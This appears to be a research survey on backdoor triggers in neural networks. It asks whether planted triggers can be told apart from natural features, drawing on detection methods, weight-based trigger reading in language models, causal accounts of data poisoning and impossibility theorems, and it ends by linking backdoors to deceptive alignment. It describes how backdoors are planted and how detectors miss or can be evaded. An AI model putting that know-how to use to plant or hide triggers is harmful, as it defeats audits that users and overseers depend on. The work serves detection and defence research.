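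Liu and colleagues also found a difference when they tried to repair networks. They took five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, stamped each reconstructed trigger on correctly labelled images and trained the networks further on these images to unlearn the connection. They then measured how large a trigger a scanner needed. For planted triggers, the average size rose from 19 to 97, and the networks lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy. For natural triggers, it rose only from 25.8 to 60.2, and the networks lost 2.8 points. This would be expected if natural triggers use features the network needs to classify ordinary images. However, the experiment covered only ten networks, and Liu and colleagues present it only as a first look.

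### Traces in the weights of image classifiers

A trigger that leaves no separate group of activations may still leave a mark on the weights. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, explain why with the last layer of a classifier. That layer gives each class i a score w_i · f(x) + b_i, where f(x) is the vector of activations it receives, w_i a vector of weights and b_i a constant. Let δ be the change that the trigger causes in f(x). For the attacker's class t to beat every other class j by a margin m, the network needs

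(w_t − w_j) · f(x) + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ m.

For a picture of a frog and t = "airplane", the first term is strongly negative when j = "frog", so the other two terms have to outweigh it. A larger w_t, a w_t closer in direction to δ, or a higher b_t can do this, and Yu and colleagues found examples of each, depending on the trigger and the architecture. They combined many such irregularities into one score per class and compared the scores with typical scores for clean models. The method detected 97.17% of more than 5,000 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models, taking about a millisecond per model. It also works on some networks in which clean and poisoned activations overlap.

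These are among the strongest results for the view that triggers leave traces. But the inequality does not depend on whether an attacker planted the feature, so the deer antlers from the previous section would also have to satisfy it to turn a truck into a deer. The low false-alarm rate shows that clean networks in this benchmark rarely have a feature that dominates the others as much as a planted trigger does, which is a difference of degree. A low rate may also be less useful than it sounds, because if one in a thousand models on a sharing site had a backdoor, about nine in ten alarms would be false.

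Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, are more cautious about weight analysis. Reviewing the whole programme, they report that it worked best on small models when the defender had a set of reference models. On large architectures, the signatures in the weights became statistically insignificant, and reconstructing the trigger was arguably more successful.

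### Reading a trigger from a language model

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to identify the trigger as well as detect the backdoor. A fine-tune is an existing "base" model that someone has trained further on a new task. Khilar fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities and to correct users who suggest a wrong answer. In the backdoored versions, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" before the question makes the model agree with the user's wrong answer instead. The auditor has the suspect model, its base and six clean fine-tunes of the same base, but never runs the suspect model.

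Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in one of the clean fine-tunes. For each token k (a word or piece of a word), let x(k) be the input to this matrix when the base model processes k. Let s(k) be the length of ΔW · x(k), averaged over a few related matrices. It measures how differently the suspect and the clean fine-tune process k.

By itself, s(k) is almost useless, because all fine-tunes of one base tend to change the same directions. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave rankings of the vocabulary that correlated at 0.78. Khilar therefore computed s(k) for pairs of clean models too, took its mean μ(k) and standard deviation d(k) over those pairs, and ranked tokens by

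z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / d(k).

The scan outputs the token with the highest z in any of the early layers it covers, excluding punctuation and very short fragments. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", that token was "ledger", out of 49,152 tokens. With the procedure fixed in advance, the top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two model families. In an earlier comparison on three designs, only the standardised score found the trigger, and it did so each time.

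The training data also contained decoy prefixes such as "Basalt ledger:", paired with honest answers, so that a method couldn't succeed just by detecting that some prefix was special. This control is imperfect because "ledger" occurs in the trigger and in two decoys. The model therefore saw it more often than words that belong to a single decoy, and part of the word's score may reflect that.

To decide whether a model had a backdoor, Khilar compared its highest z with the highest z from held-out clean models. Every backdoored model exceeded this threshold. The margin was 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold on SmolLM2-360M (the model on which Khilar developed the method), 1.96 to 6.95 times on GPT-2-medium, and 1.34 to 4.52 times on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The Qwen threshold rests on a single clean model.

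Khilar then tested six clean models, and two that had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold. The learning rate sets how much the weights change at each update. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to the size typical of clean models, none of the six exceeded the threshold, and the method still detected every backdoor in that run. The fix is sensible, but the need for it shows that whether a model exceeded the original threshold depended partly on how it was trained. A different optimizer or dataset might need another correction.

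The trace is also separate from the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In one Qwen model, the method still ranked the trigger first after further training had destroyed the backdoor. An attacker who knows the statistic can suppress it without weakening the backdoor. All the main experiments use one artificial task, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples, on models of at most half a billion parameters. Khilar also cites an earlier weights-only detector whose area under the curve fell from 1 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance.

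Harmless fine-tuning can also tie a behaviour to a word. A company might train its assistant to give one-line answers whenever a message starts with "Brief:". The weights would have to treat that word specially too, and it would probably get a high z. Khilar's clean models learned honest answers with no such trigger word, so the experiments compare backdoors with ordinary training, not with harmless rules of the same form.

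### Recognising the trigger and changing the behaviour

For a trigger to work, a language model must recognise the phrase and then act differently. *LLM Forensics* finds that these two steps use different directions inside the network. This helps identify what part of a backdoor is new.

The study uses Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers built in harmless triggers. After "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues an English text in French, and another phrase produces German. The researchers compared three types of text: prompts with the trigger, ordinary translation requests, and random samples of training data. Without the translation requests, they could have mistaken a direction that only represents French for one that recognises the trigger. They removed directions from triggered prompts, or added them to ordinary ones, and measured how often the model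 changed language.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers found directions that detected the French trigger with an F1 score of 1.0, meaning no misses and no false alarms, in all three parts of the layer they examined most closely. Adding directions from the attention and feed-forward outputs to ordinary prompts produced French at most 2% of the time, but adding one from the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to, produced French 89% of the time. Removing a selected set of residual-stream directions cut the French rate on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Removal worked equally well for German, cutting the rate from 92% to zero, but adding a direction in the same layer never produced German. They suggest that the model had seen too little German.

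The researchers also trained the sparse autoencoders on text with the triggers removed, as an auditor who doesn't know the phrase would have to. They still found directions that switched ordinary prompts to French 91% of the time and to German 93% of the time. The model has a mechanism for changing language because it is bilingual, and the trigger uses that mechanism. But without triggered text, the researchers could not identify how the phrase causes the change of language.

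In this case, the part of the backdoor that produces the behaviour is mostly not distinctive. The new part recognises a rare phrase. Models also learn to recognise rare phrases, such as chemical names and book titles, from ordinary training, so an auditor who finds a feature that responds specifically to an odd phrase still has to find out what it causes the model to do.

### Assumptions about size and accuracy

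Besides latent separability, Khaddaj and colleagues list assumptions that defenses make about the trigger's shape, usually that it is small. This is reasonable, since a large pattern is easier to notice. A scanner also needs some size limit, because a picture of a whole deer will make a model label any image "deer". But the pasted hats from the previous section are a counterexample, and even without triggers like those, no limit works well on the TrojAI models. Polygon triggers in round 2 covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues raised ABS's limit to 3,200 pixels to catch them all, ABS could produce over 400 false alarms on the 552 clean models, while a lower limit misses the larger triggers.

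EX-RAY drops the assumption that a trigger is small and assumes instead that it is irrelevant to the class. Liu and colleagues tested it on backdoors whose trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, such as a car and an airplane in one picture. With a trigger size limit large enough to find these, ABS flagged all five backdoored networks but also all 20 clean ones. EX-RAY reduced the false alarms to four and kept all five detections.

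Some defenses assume that poisoned examples don't improve predictions on clean ones. Training on frog images labelled "airplane" doesn't help a network recognise frogs or airplanes, so a group of such images stands out. Khaddaj and colleagues credit a defense of this type with state-of-the-art results against a range of attacks, and it requires no assumptions about the trigger's appearance or about activations. But like Chen and colleagues' retraining test, it relies on false labels, which clean-label attacks don't use.

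### A typical difference or a difference in kind

To show a difference in kind, a trace would have to appear with every planted trigger and with no natural feature. None of the traces found so far meets either condition. Some planted triggers don't separate in activation space, and EX-RAY can misclassify a planted red polygon as natural. ABS and EX-RAY also flag clean models, as does Khilar's test after a change of learning rate.

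The evidence supports a fairly large typical difference between planted triggers and natural features. An attacker wants a small number of training examples to teach the model a trigger that overrides all other features in any input, which natural features rarely have to do. Most of the traces result from this requirement, so they are strongest in the attacks that work best. An attacker who accepts a lower success rate or puts more effort into the design can often reduce them.

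It is unclear how typical the difference is, because researchers have tested detectors mostly on attacks that are easy to detect. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses. The vast majority tested only dirty-label attacks, and almost none considered an attacker who knows the defense. Over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are small, simple image sets, and about 20% used ImageNet. In over 3,000 experiments of their own, Abad and colleagues found that how well a defense worked varied substantially with the set-up.

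The traces are most useful to someone who knows how the model was trained. A company that trains its own models can train clean ones with the same settings and learn which values are normal. Someone who downloads a single model usually doesn't know the learning rate, the data or the number of training steps, so they may not be able to tell whether an unusual value comes from one of these or from an attack.

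## The view that the difference lies in origin and cause

On this view, a trigger differs from a natural feature in what produced its correlation with the label, even though the two might look alike on every measurement. Whiskers predict "cat" because cats have whiskers, whereas a red square predicts "airplane" because the same person drew the square on training images and changed their labels.

### The attacker as a common cause

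A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects. For the red-square attack, it looks like this:

object's shape → label ← attacker's choice → red square

In a clean example, the object's shape determines the label. In a poisoned one, the attacker's choice produces both the trigger square and the label, so the two appear together although neither affects the other. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. Zhang, Liu and colleagues proposed this account in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (2023), though their causal graph has one node for the whole image instead of separate nodes for the shape and the square.

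Causal inference has a standard correction for confounders. Let X be the image, Y the label, and B equal 1 if the attacker altered the example and 0 otherwise. Ordinary training estimates P(Y | X), which averages over B according to how likely an attack is *given this image*. The corrected quantity uses the overall frequency of attacks instead:

P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | X, B = 1) · P(B = 1) + P(Y | X, B = 0) · P(B = 0).

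Suppose 1% of the training set is poisoned, and a model is shown a picture of a frog with a red square. Every training image with a square is poisoned and labelled "airplane", so ordinary training gives "airplane" a probability close to 1. The corrected formula gives the attacked case a weight of only 0.01, so "frog" gets 0.99 if an honest labeller would call the picture a frog.

A defender can't compute this directly, because nobody recorded B. Even with a perfect record, the training set contains no unpoisoned frog with a red square, so the 0.99 depends on a guess about how an honest labeller would treat one. In *Mind Control Through Causal Inference*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the formula for backdoor attacks, but their proof needs an assumption that excludes this case.

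Zhang and colleagues therefore use a substitute for B. They train a first network on the poisoned data for only about five passes, because networks tend to learn a trigger faster than they learn what frogs look like. They then train a second network whose internal representation has to be as independent as possible of the first one's. Each example also gets a weight

w = L₁ / (L₁ + L₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are the two networks' losses on it. If the first network fits a stamped frog with a loss of 0.01 and the second has a loss of 1, the frog's weight is about 0.01. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this cut the average success rate of six attacks from 99.65% to 1.60%.

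The defense did much worse when Hu and colleagues tested it with a different network and a partly different set of attacks. On average, attacks still succeeded 30.49% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 48.17% of the time on a subset of ImageNet. One attack, which blends a pattern into the whole picture, succeeded 97.04% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.96% in the original experiments. Hu and colleagues were comparing the defense with their own, which uses an image's frequency spectrum as the substitute for B. They concede that their method assumes triggers contain high-frequency detail.

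One defense looks for features that a network learns early, and the other looks for unusual frequencies. Neither observes the cause of a correlation. A natural feature can have either property, so in practice these properties are traces like those in the previous section.

### When the attacker changes only images or only labels

The graph above fits dirty-label attacks. In a clean-label attack, the attacker takes images already labelled "airplane" and draws squares on them, so the arrows run

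label → attacker's choice → red square.

The square is now an effect of the class, much as whiskers are an effect of being a cat.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes the reverse case, in which the attacker selects some training images and falsifies their labels but leaves the images alone. If the attacker selects them by a pattern they already contain, the arrows run

pattern → attacker's choice → label.

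Here the attacker has planted only the association.

In all three attacks, the correlation depends on the attacker's decision, which affects only data the attacker can reach. The correlation between whiskers and cats, by contrast, holds in photographs from any source.

### Checking the correlation on fresh data

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) attributes a trigger's correlation with the label to distorted sampling, which creates a correlation absent from the true distribution. This suggests testing whether the correlation persists in fresh data from a trusted source. In the poisoned CIFAR-10 set, all images with a red square are labeled "airplane", compared with 10% of the others. In the fresh data, about 10% of images should have that label, with or without a red square.

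A single correctly labeled photograph of a frog with a red square would disprove the rule that red squares always mean "airplane". But if one photograph in 10,000 has such a square, the defender needs about 10,000 trusted photographs to expect to find one. It is easier to draw the square on trusted photographs and see whether the model's answers change. This works because a person can see that the square doesn't change which object is in the photograph.

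Both versions require the defender to know which pattern to check. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) reports that further training on a small amount of trusted data, which doesn't require this knowledge, significantly weakened the backdoors in a poisoned model. All of this assumes that the trusted data are clean.

### Planted and spurious are separate properties

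The table applies two questions to four features from the earlier sections: did someone plant the feature, and is it spurious?

| Feature | Planted? | Spurious? | Correlation in fresh data from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square on images labelled "airplane" | Yes | Yes | Disappears |
| Source tag on PASCAL VOC horses | No | Yes | Disappears |
| Hats pasted on correctly labelled cats | Yes | Yes | Disappears, unless cats there also wear hats |
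| A cat's ear | No | No | Remains |

The fresh-data test gives the same result for the first three cases, although nobody planted the tag and the cats in hats have correct labels. It finds spurious features whether or not an attacker was involved. It can also miss them, because if the fresh horse pictures came from the website that added the tags, they would show the same correlation.

None of the four features is both planted and genuine, but such a case is easy to construct. Suppose an attacker adds thousands of correctly labelled close-ups of cat ears to the training data, until the model classifies anything with pointed ears as a cat, including a person in a costume headband. The correlation would pass any test on fresh data, since cats do have pointed ears. The attacker has changed how heavily the model relies on pointed ears, which the test doesn't measure.

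Causal graphs don't always separate genuine features from spurious ones either. *BBCaL* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) includes a graph for a clean picture of a fish that puts both the fish and the surrounding water on the legitimate path to the prediction. A model that recognised fish mainly by water would therefore be using a legitimate path according to that graph.

*This looks more like that* (2021) divides artifacts in training data by intent. Accidental ones are "Clever Hans" artifacts, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its owner's reactions, and malicious ones are backdoors. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) tests both types with the same 3-by-3 grey patch. The Clever Hans version, in which 25% of the airplane pictures had the patch, was harder to detect in the network's activations. The paper attributes this to the real airplanes in those pictures,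 which many of the backdoored pictures lacked.

However, the researchers inserted both patches themselves. A clean-label attacker would also produce airplane pictures with a patch and a correct label. The comparison therefore shows the effect of false labels, and the result would have been the same whatever anyone intended.

If planted and accidental artifacts are this similar, defenses against one should help against the other. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) suggests sharing defenses in this way and notes that only a few studies have treated backdoor attacks as a problem of spurious correlation.

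### Abnormal reliance on a feature

A model can also rely too much on a good feature. The C function strcpy copies text without checking whether it fits, which can create security holes, so a model that looks for defective code should pay attention to it. *Securing Code Understanding*, the June 2026 study of code models, therefore doesn't count strcpy as a natural backdoor merely because it predicts defects well. It warns about abnormal reliance, which begins when a model gives a feature far more weight than the rest of the evidence justifies.

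The study looked for natural backdoors in five normally trained code models, across 44 combinations of model, task and target output. For each combination, an automated search tried to find a new variable or function name that would push the model towards the target output on clean programs. Renaming a variable consistently doesn't change what a program does, so the correct answer should stay the same.

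The results varied widely by model and task. In classifying code as defective or not, the names found for the model UniXcoder changed its answer 62.30% of the time in one direction and 73.82% in the other, compared with only 2.84% and 9.94% for CodeT5. Planted triggers succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the same task. When the models summarized or repaired code, most of the natural rates were below 10%. The higher natural rates are still worrying, although a two-class task is easy to disrupt because every changed answer is the target answer.

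The study also measured how far triggers move the activations in another model, CodeBERT. In the last layer, the average distance was 7.82 for planted triggers and 2.82 for natural ones, but in each of the first seven layers, natural triggers moved the activations further. A detector that used only early layers and classified triggers with larger shifts as planted would label natural triggers as planted and planted ones as natural.

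The training data is part of the cause. In code search and summarisation, every trigger examined contained at least one word whose concentration in examples with the target output was more than three standard deviations above the average word's. Code with the name "align_FN_loads_sam_filename" appeared on average 30.99% of the way down CodeBERT's search results. Removing the biased word, "filename", moved it down to 40.86%, while removing other words generally had much less effect.

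Data bias doesn't explain all the weaknesses the search finds, though. The most biased words did only slightly better than random words when used alone. One name that made CodeBERT miss a defect was "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice", and "Choice" doesn't occur in the data for that task. The model can't have learned a correlation for that word from those data, so some of the weaknesses may have little to do with natural features.

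In defect detection, further training against the discovered names reduced their average success rate from about 37% to about 3%. The repair did not depend on where the reliance came from, which supports the study's decision to focus on reliance. But the names used in the repair and the test came from the same search, so names it missed could still work.

The study gives no threshold for "abnormal", and the boundary with legitimate features stays unclear because, as it admits, one feature can carry both real information and accidental bias. One way to make the criterion more precise is to add the feature to inputs that did not have label y and compute

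excess reliance = (share the model now labels y) − (share for which y is now correct).

For the small white square at 1% poison, this measure is 74.20% minus zero. For strcpy, the second term could be large, since adding an unchecked copy can make a safe program unsafe. The over-learned cat ears would score high even though they are a genuine feature. The measure still only gives a degree, and someone who understands the task has to decide which labels are correct. It also gives a planted feature and an accidental one the same score if the model relies on them equally.

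### A backdoor as something an attacker knows and controls

Older definitions of a backdoor in computer security make origin essential. Thomas (2018), in *Backdoor detection systems for embedded devices*, says a system contains a backdoor when it *intentionally* includes a way to trigger functions that subvert its expected security. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposes that a mechanism must meet all three criteria of intent, consent and access. These are proposals more than settled usage, and Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, complain that the term had no rigorous definition. Any definition that requires intent excludes the horse tag.

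A security researcher could therefore reply to Khaddaj and colleagues that a trigger is a backdoor because an attacker knows it and controls the model with it, whatever it looks like. The tennis ball tests this reply because nobody planted it, but anyone who knows about it can change the model's answer by drawing a yellow circle on a picture. If knowledge and control are sufficient, the tennis ball becomes a backdoor when somebody discovers it, although the model hasn't changed. If intent is also necessary, the tennis ball is an ordinary vulnerability, like a flaw in traditional software, and *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* makes that comparison.

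Anyone can use a tennis ball, and people other than the attacker can often exploit a backdoor too, so exclusive control does not reliably separate backdoor triggers from natural features. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) show this in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*. Working without the original triggers or the training data, they put a noise-removing network in front of each poisoned image classifier to make it less sensitive to tiny changes. They then computed large alterations to images that changed the combined system's answers. These alterations often contained conspicuous patches of colour related to the hidden trigger. A person picked out a patch, and pasting it or its colour on other images worked at least as well as the original trigger.

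The same procedure did not break clean classifiers, so poisoning had changed the models. But anyone with access to the models could exploit that change, not just the attacker. The method works only on patch triggers and relies on a person to judge which regions look suspicious.

An attacker has one advantage over someone who discovers the tennis ball, because the attacker can choose the trigger beforehand. The attacker can pick something inconspicuous and a useful label, such as a sticker that makes the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, while the discoverer has only a yellow circle and the label "tennis ball". *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) builds a related requirement into a formal game, where the attacker must insert a backdoor for a randomly drawn trigger and can't reuse an existing weakness.

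The origin of a trigger also affects what a model's owner should do after finding it. Repairing the model and improving the data may be enough for an accidental trigger. If somebody planted it, the owner should also distrust other data from the same supplier and expect that person to try again.

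## Whether a detector can work without assumptions

The argument about two histories doesn't cover most published attacks, because their data could hardly have arisen innocently. However, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that, for data as varied as photographs, no single detector can feasibly catch every attack whose examples differ clearly from clean ones. Other theorems describe different obstacles, and not all of them bear on whether a trigger is just a feature.

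### Backdoor detection as a statistical test

In Pichler and colleagues' set-up, clean training examples (images with their labels) come from a distribution P₀, and poisoned ones come from another distribution P_b. In an attack, each training example is poisoned with probability γ, so the training set comes from the mixture

P₁ = γP_b + (1 − γ)P₀.

The N training examples all come from either P₀ or P₁, with equal probability, and the detector has to determine which. Its error is the probability that it is wrong, so guessing has an error of 1/2. An *α-error* detector has an error of at most α for every allowed pair (P₀, P_b).

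The rules have to exclude pairs of distributions that are nearly equal, because no detector could tell them apart. Pichler and colleagues use the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. They require a distance of at least 1 − β between P₀ and P_b. With β = 0.001, poisoned examples hardly ever resemble clean ones, which makes the detector's task much easier.

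They then compare four types of detector:

| Type | What the detector receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and M extra clean examples |
| 1 | The training set and M extra clean examples |
| 2 | The training set and the exact clean distribution P₀ |
| 3 | The training set, P₀ and the poisoned distribution P_b |

Each type of detector can do everything the previous type can. Someone with the training set can train the model, and someone who knows P₀ can generate any number of clean examples. So if Type 2 detectors fail, Types 0 and 1 fail too. Scanners such as ABS and EX-RAY, which take a model and a few clean images, are Type 0.

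Type 3 is a classical problem. The best detector picks whichever of P₀ and P₁ makes the training set more probable. Its error is 1/2 − ½TV(P₀ᴺ, P₁ᴺ), where TV is the total variation distance and the superscript N means N independent draws.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Theorem 1 in the paper concerns Type 2. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every Type 2 detector has a worst-case error of 1/2, however large the training set. If there are |X| possible examples, an α-error detector needs at least

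N ≥ −L/2 + √(L²/4 + (β|X| − 1)·L), where L = ln(1/(2α)).

Suppose there are one million possible examples, β is 0.5 and the detector may err 5% of the time. Then L = ln 10 ≈ 2.303, and

N ≥ −1.15 + √(1.33 + 499,999 × 2.303) ≈ 1,072.

The proof uses the following attack. Clean data is drawn from one million equally likely examples. The attacker fills a secret list with 500,000 random picks from these and draws every poisoned example from the list. As long as the training set uses no entry of the list twice, it looks exactly like a random sample of clean data. Only repeats can reveal the attack, and they are rare in small training sets for the same reason that shared birthdays are rare in small groups.

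A Type 3 detector has the list and can check each example against it. If every training example in an attack is poisoned, four examples are enough for an error below 5%, because the list covers at most half of the possible examples and a clean set has at most a 1 in 16 chance of falling entirely on it. Without the list, a detector needs at least 1,072 examples even in this extreme case.

For real datasets, Pichler and colleagues count every combination of pixel values or table entries as a possible example. The table gives their results for α = 0.1 and β = 0.001.

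| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| LISA (traffic signs) | 256³⁰⁷²⁰⁰ | 10³⁶⁹⁹⁰⁴ |
| ImageNet | 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ | 10¹⁸¹²⁵² |
| CIFAR-10 | 256³⁰⁷² | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 256⁷⁸⁴ | 10⁹⁴² |
| MNIST in pure black and white | 2⁷⁸⁴ | 10¹¹⁶ |
| Adult (census records) | at least 7 × 10²¹ | 10⁹ |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | at least 3 × 10¹³ | 10⁵ |
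| Iris (flower measurements) | at least 2.2 million | 10 |

Of the datasets in the table, only Iris, with 150 flowers, is large enough to meet its bound. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and no realistic amount of further data collection would make it large enough.

More clean examples don't help either. M doesn't appear in the bound, because even an unlimited supply of clean examples could reveal only P₀, which a Type 2 detector already has, and not what the attacker did.

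There is a positive result for very small sets of possible examples. The detector compares how often each example occurs in the training set with its probability under P₀, and raises an alarm if the total variation distance between the two is at least γ(1 − β)/2. This achieves error α whenever

α > 2|X| · exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/|X|²).

With ten possible examples, 10% poison, β = 0.5 and α = 0.05, about 120,000 training examples are enough for detection. With one million possible examples, the same formula gives about 3.5 × 10¹⁵. The first theorem rules out detection only below 1,072 examples, so the two theorems leave a huge range unresolved.

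The bound also vanishes when β = 0, meaning poisoned examples could never occur in clean data. A detector that knows P₀ then only has to look for an impossible example. A frog with a red square and the label "airplane" is nearly impossible in clean data, which helps explain why detectors do well on dirty-label attacks.

### What the worst case leaves out

The attack in the proof is harmless. Its secret list consists of random clean examples, so, barring repeats, a model trained on them is no more likely to have a backdoor than one trained on clean data. It still counts as an attack because the definition requires only that P_b be far from P₀. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't rule out a detector for every attack that *works*.

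Pichler and colleagues give an example in which the attack works. Each training example is a point in the plane with a label of +1 or −1, and clean points scatter around (1, 1) or (−1, −1) according to their label. The detector multiplies each point by its label, measures how far the result lies along one fixed direction, and tests whether these numbers follow the distribution expected of clean data. An attacker who knows the direction can flip a point's label and shift the point so that the distribution stays the same. With 150 points and half of the data poisoned, the test gave a p-value of 0.24, too high to indicate poisoning, although the classifier's decision boundary had moved.

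The example works for any direction the detector might use. But in this case the altered points lie about seven standard deviations from the clean ones along the perpendicular direction, so a detector that used that direction would catch them easily. Every detector in this family has a blind spot, which depends on the direction it uses.

Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to be "adversary-aware", meaning that it must assume something about the data or the attack. A Type 1 detector has to decide whether the training set comes from the same distribution as the extra clean examples, which is a form of out-of-distribution detection. They also show that if an assumption restricts the allowed pairs (P₀, P_b) enough to make this problem learnable, a Type 1 detector with enough clean examples can perform as close as one likes to the best Type 3 detector.

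Out-of-distribution detection also requires some restriction on the data. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that no method works uniformly if nearly all normal data and nearly all abnormal data can lie anywhere among arbitrarily many separate regions.

### A game with a randomly drawn trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), restricts the attacker in a different way. Models in this paper are functions that return 0 or 1, and a trigger is a single input. The attacker may alter the function directly, without going through training data. The defender has to decide whether an input that arrives while the model is in use is the trigger. The game has four steps:

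1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from a class F, such as all networks of a certain shape.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of the inputs from D.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with x*. The defender sees the function's full description and has to decide which pair it is.

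If attackers could choose the trigger themselves, an easy strategy would be to find two functions that agree on most inputs and pick an input on which the functions disagree, as ARC explains in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. Suppose two image models differ only on pictures with hats, which the first always labels "cat" and the second labels by the animal. The first model has a backdoor if the second is the original, but if the first is the original, someone has given the second an exception for hats. The functions themselves don't show which came first, so inserting a backdoor and removing one can look the same.

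Christiano and colleagues give an example in which this symmetry is exact. The inputs are strings of 20 bits, about a million of them, all equally likely, and each function in F returns 1 on exactly one special input. Suppose the attacker may choose both functions after seeing x*. The attacker makes x* the special input of f and gives f* a random special input elsewhere, so the two functions disagree on only two inputs, one of which is x*. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*. In both cases, the function's special input is random, and the input the defender receives is also random and unrelated to it. After a small adjustment for ties, the two cases have exactly the same distribution, so no defender can do better than guessing.

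The order of the steps in the real game prevents this. The attacker has to commit to f before x* is chosen at random, so x* is almost certainly not the special input of f. Then f returns 0 on x*, and f* has to return 1 there, so x* must be the special input of f*. The defender can flag any input on which the function returns 1, and will be wrong in about one game in a million.

### When the defender wins the game

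For a general class F, the outcome depends on its *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which functions in F can assign every possible combination of labels. It measures how flexible the class is, and ARC notes that for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. Christiano and colleagues prove that, as the VC dimension grows, the best probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

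max(1/2, 1 − Θ(ε · VC(F))),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender's chance of winning therefore approaches 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/VC(F). For a network with a VC dimension of ten million, the backdoor would have to change far fewer than one input in ten million.

Detection fails above this threshold because the other labels can carry no information about what the label the attacker changed used to be. A class of VC dimension d can produce every labelling of some set of d inputs. If those inputs have random labels and the attacker changes one, the result is another random labelling.

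Below the threshold, a defender who has received a function f′ and an input x′ can use a vote:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs from D and label them with f′.
2. Use these labelled inputs to predict the label of x′, with a method that learns functions in F from examples.
3. Repeat with new samples and take the majority prediction.
4. Flag x′ if the majority disagrees with f′(x′).

The samples are small enough that at least four in five should contain no input on which f and f* disagree, so those samples reflect only the original function's behaviour. The samples also have to be large enough for accurate predictions, and both conditions can hold only if ε is small compared with 1/d. If d = 10 and ε = 0.00001, each sample has about 20,000 inputs, and with enough votes the defender loses at most about 0.15% of games. If ε = 0.001, each sample can have only about 200 inputs, and the guarantee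 is only that the defender loses at most about 15% of games.

The vote separates rare exceptions from regular behaviour. If a trigger pattern appeared in 1% of ordinary inputs, nearly every large sample would contain it, and the newly learned functions would reproduce the suspect model's response to it. They would do the same for hats or any other natural feature common in D. The guarantee therefore covers the triggers that least resemble ordinary features.

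*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) gives a positive result for a learner who can find the classifier that does best on the training set under the worst patch available to the attacker. If the associated class of losses has finite VC dimension, the learner can, given enough examples and with high probability, either train a classifier that resists the backdoor or reject the training set as corrupted. This guarantee also depends on an assumption about the attack, because the learner needs to know which patches to consider.

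### Is a random trigger realistic?

In the game, the attacker has to work with a random trigger, whereas the person who put a yellow square on a stop sign chose the square. This is a real restriction, but the attacker may choose the distribution D. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a different game, in which the distribution is fixed and the attacker picks the inputs. According to the paper, the two definitions are therefore not directly comparable. It also gives a defense for all tasks with bounded VC dimension, so the link between defense and learning doesn't depend entirely on the trigger being random.

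ARC calls the random trigger a simple stand-in for a missing asymmetry. Its interest in backdoors comes from deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. In that case, nobody draws the trigger at random. ARC doubts that the vote would work there, since training a new model from scratch could produce the same problem.

For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a defense that doesn't relearn anything. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a share 2⁻ᵏ of them follows any given path with k checks. Suppose f and f* are trees with at most 1,000 end points each, and f* may disagree with f on at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs. If x* reached its answer after fewer than 30 checks in both trees, at least 2⁻⁵⁸ of all inputs would follow the same two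 paths and get the same conflicting answers, exceeding the limit. At least one of the two paths must therefore have 30 or more checks.

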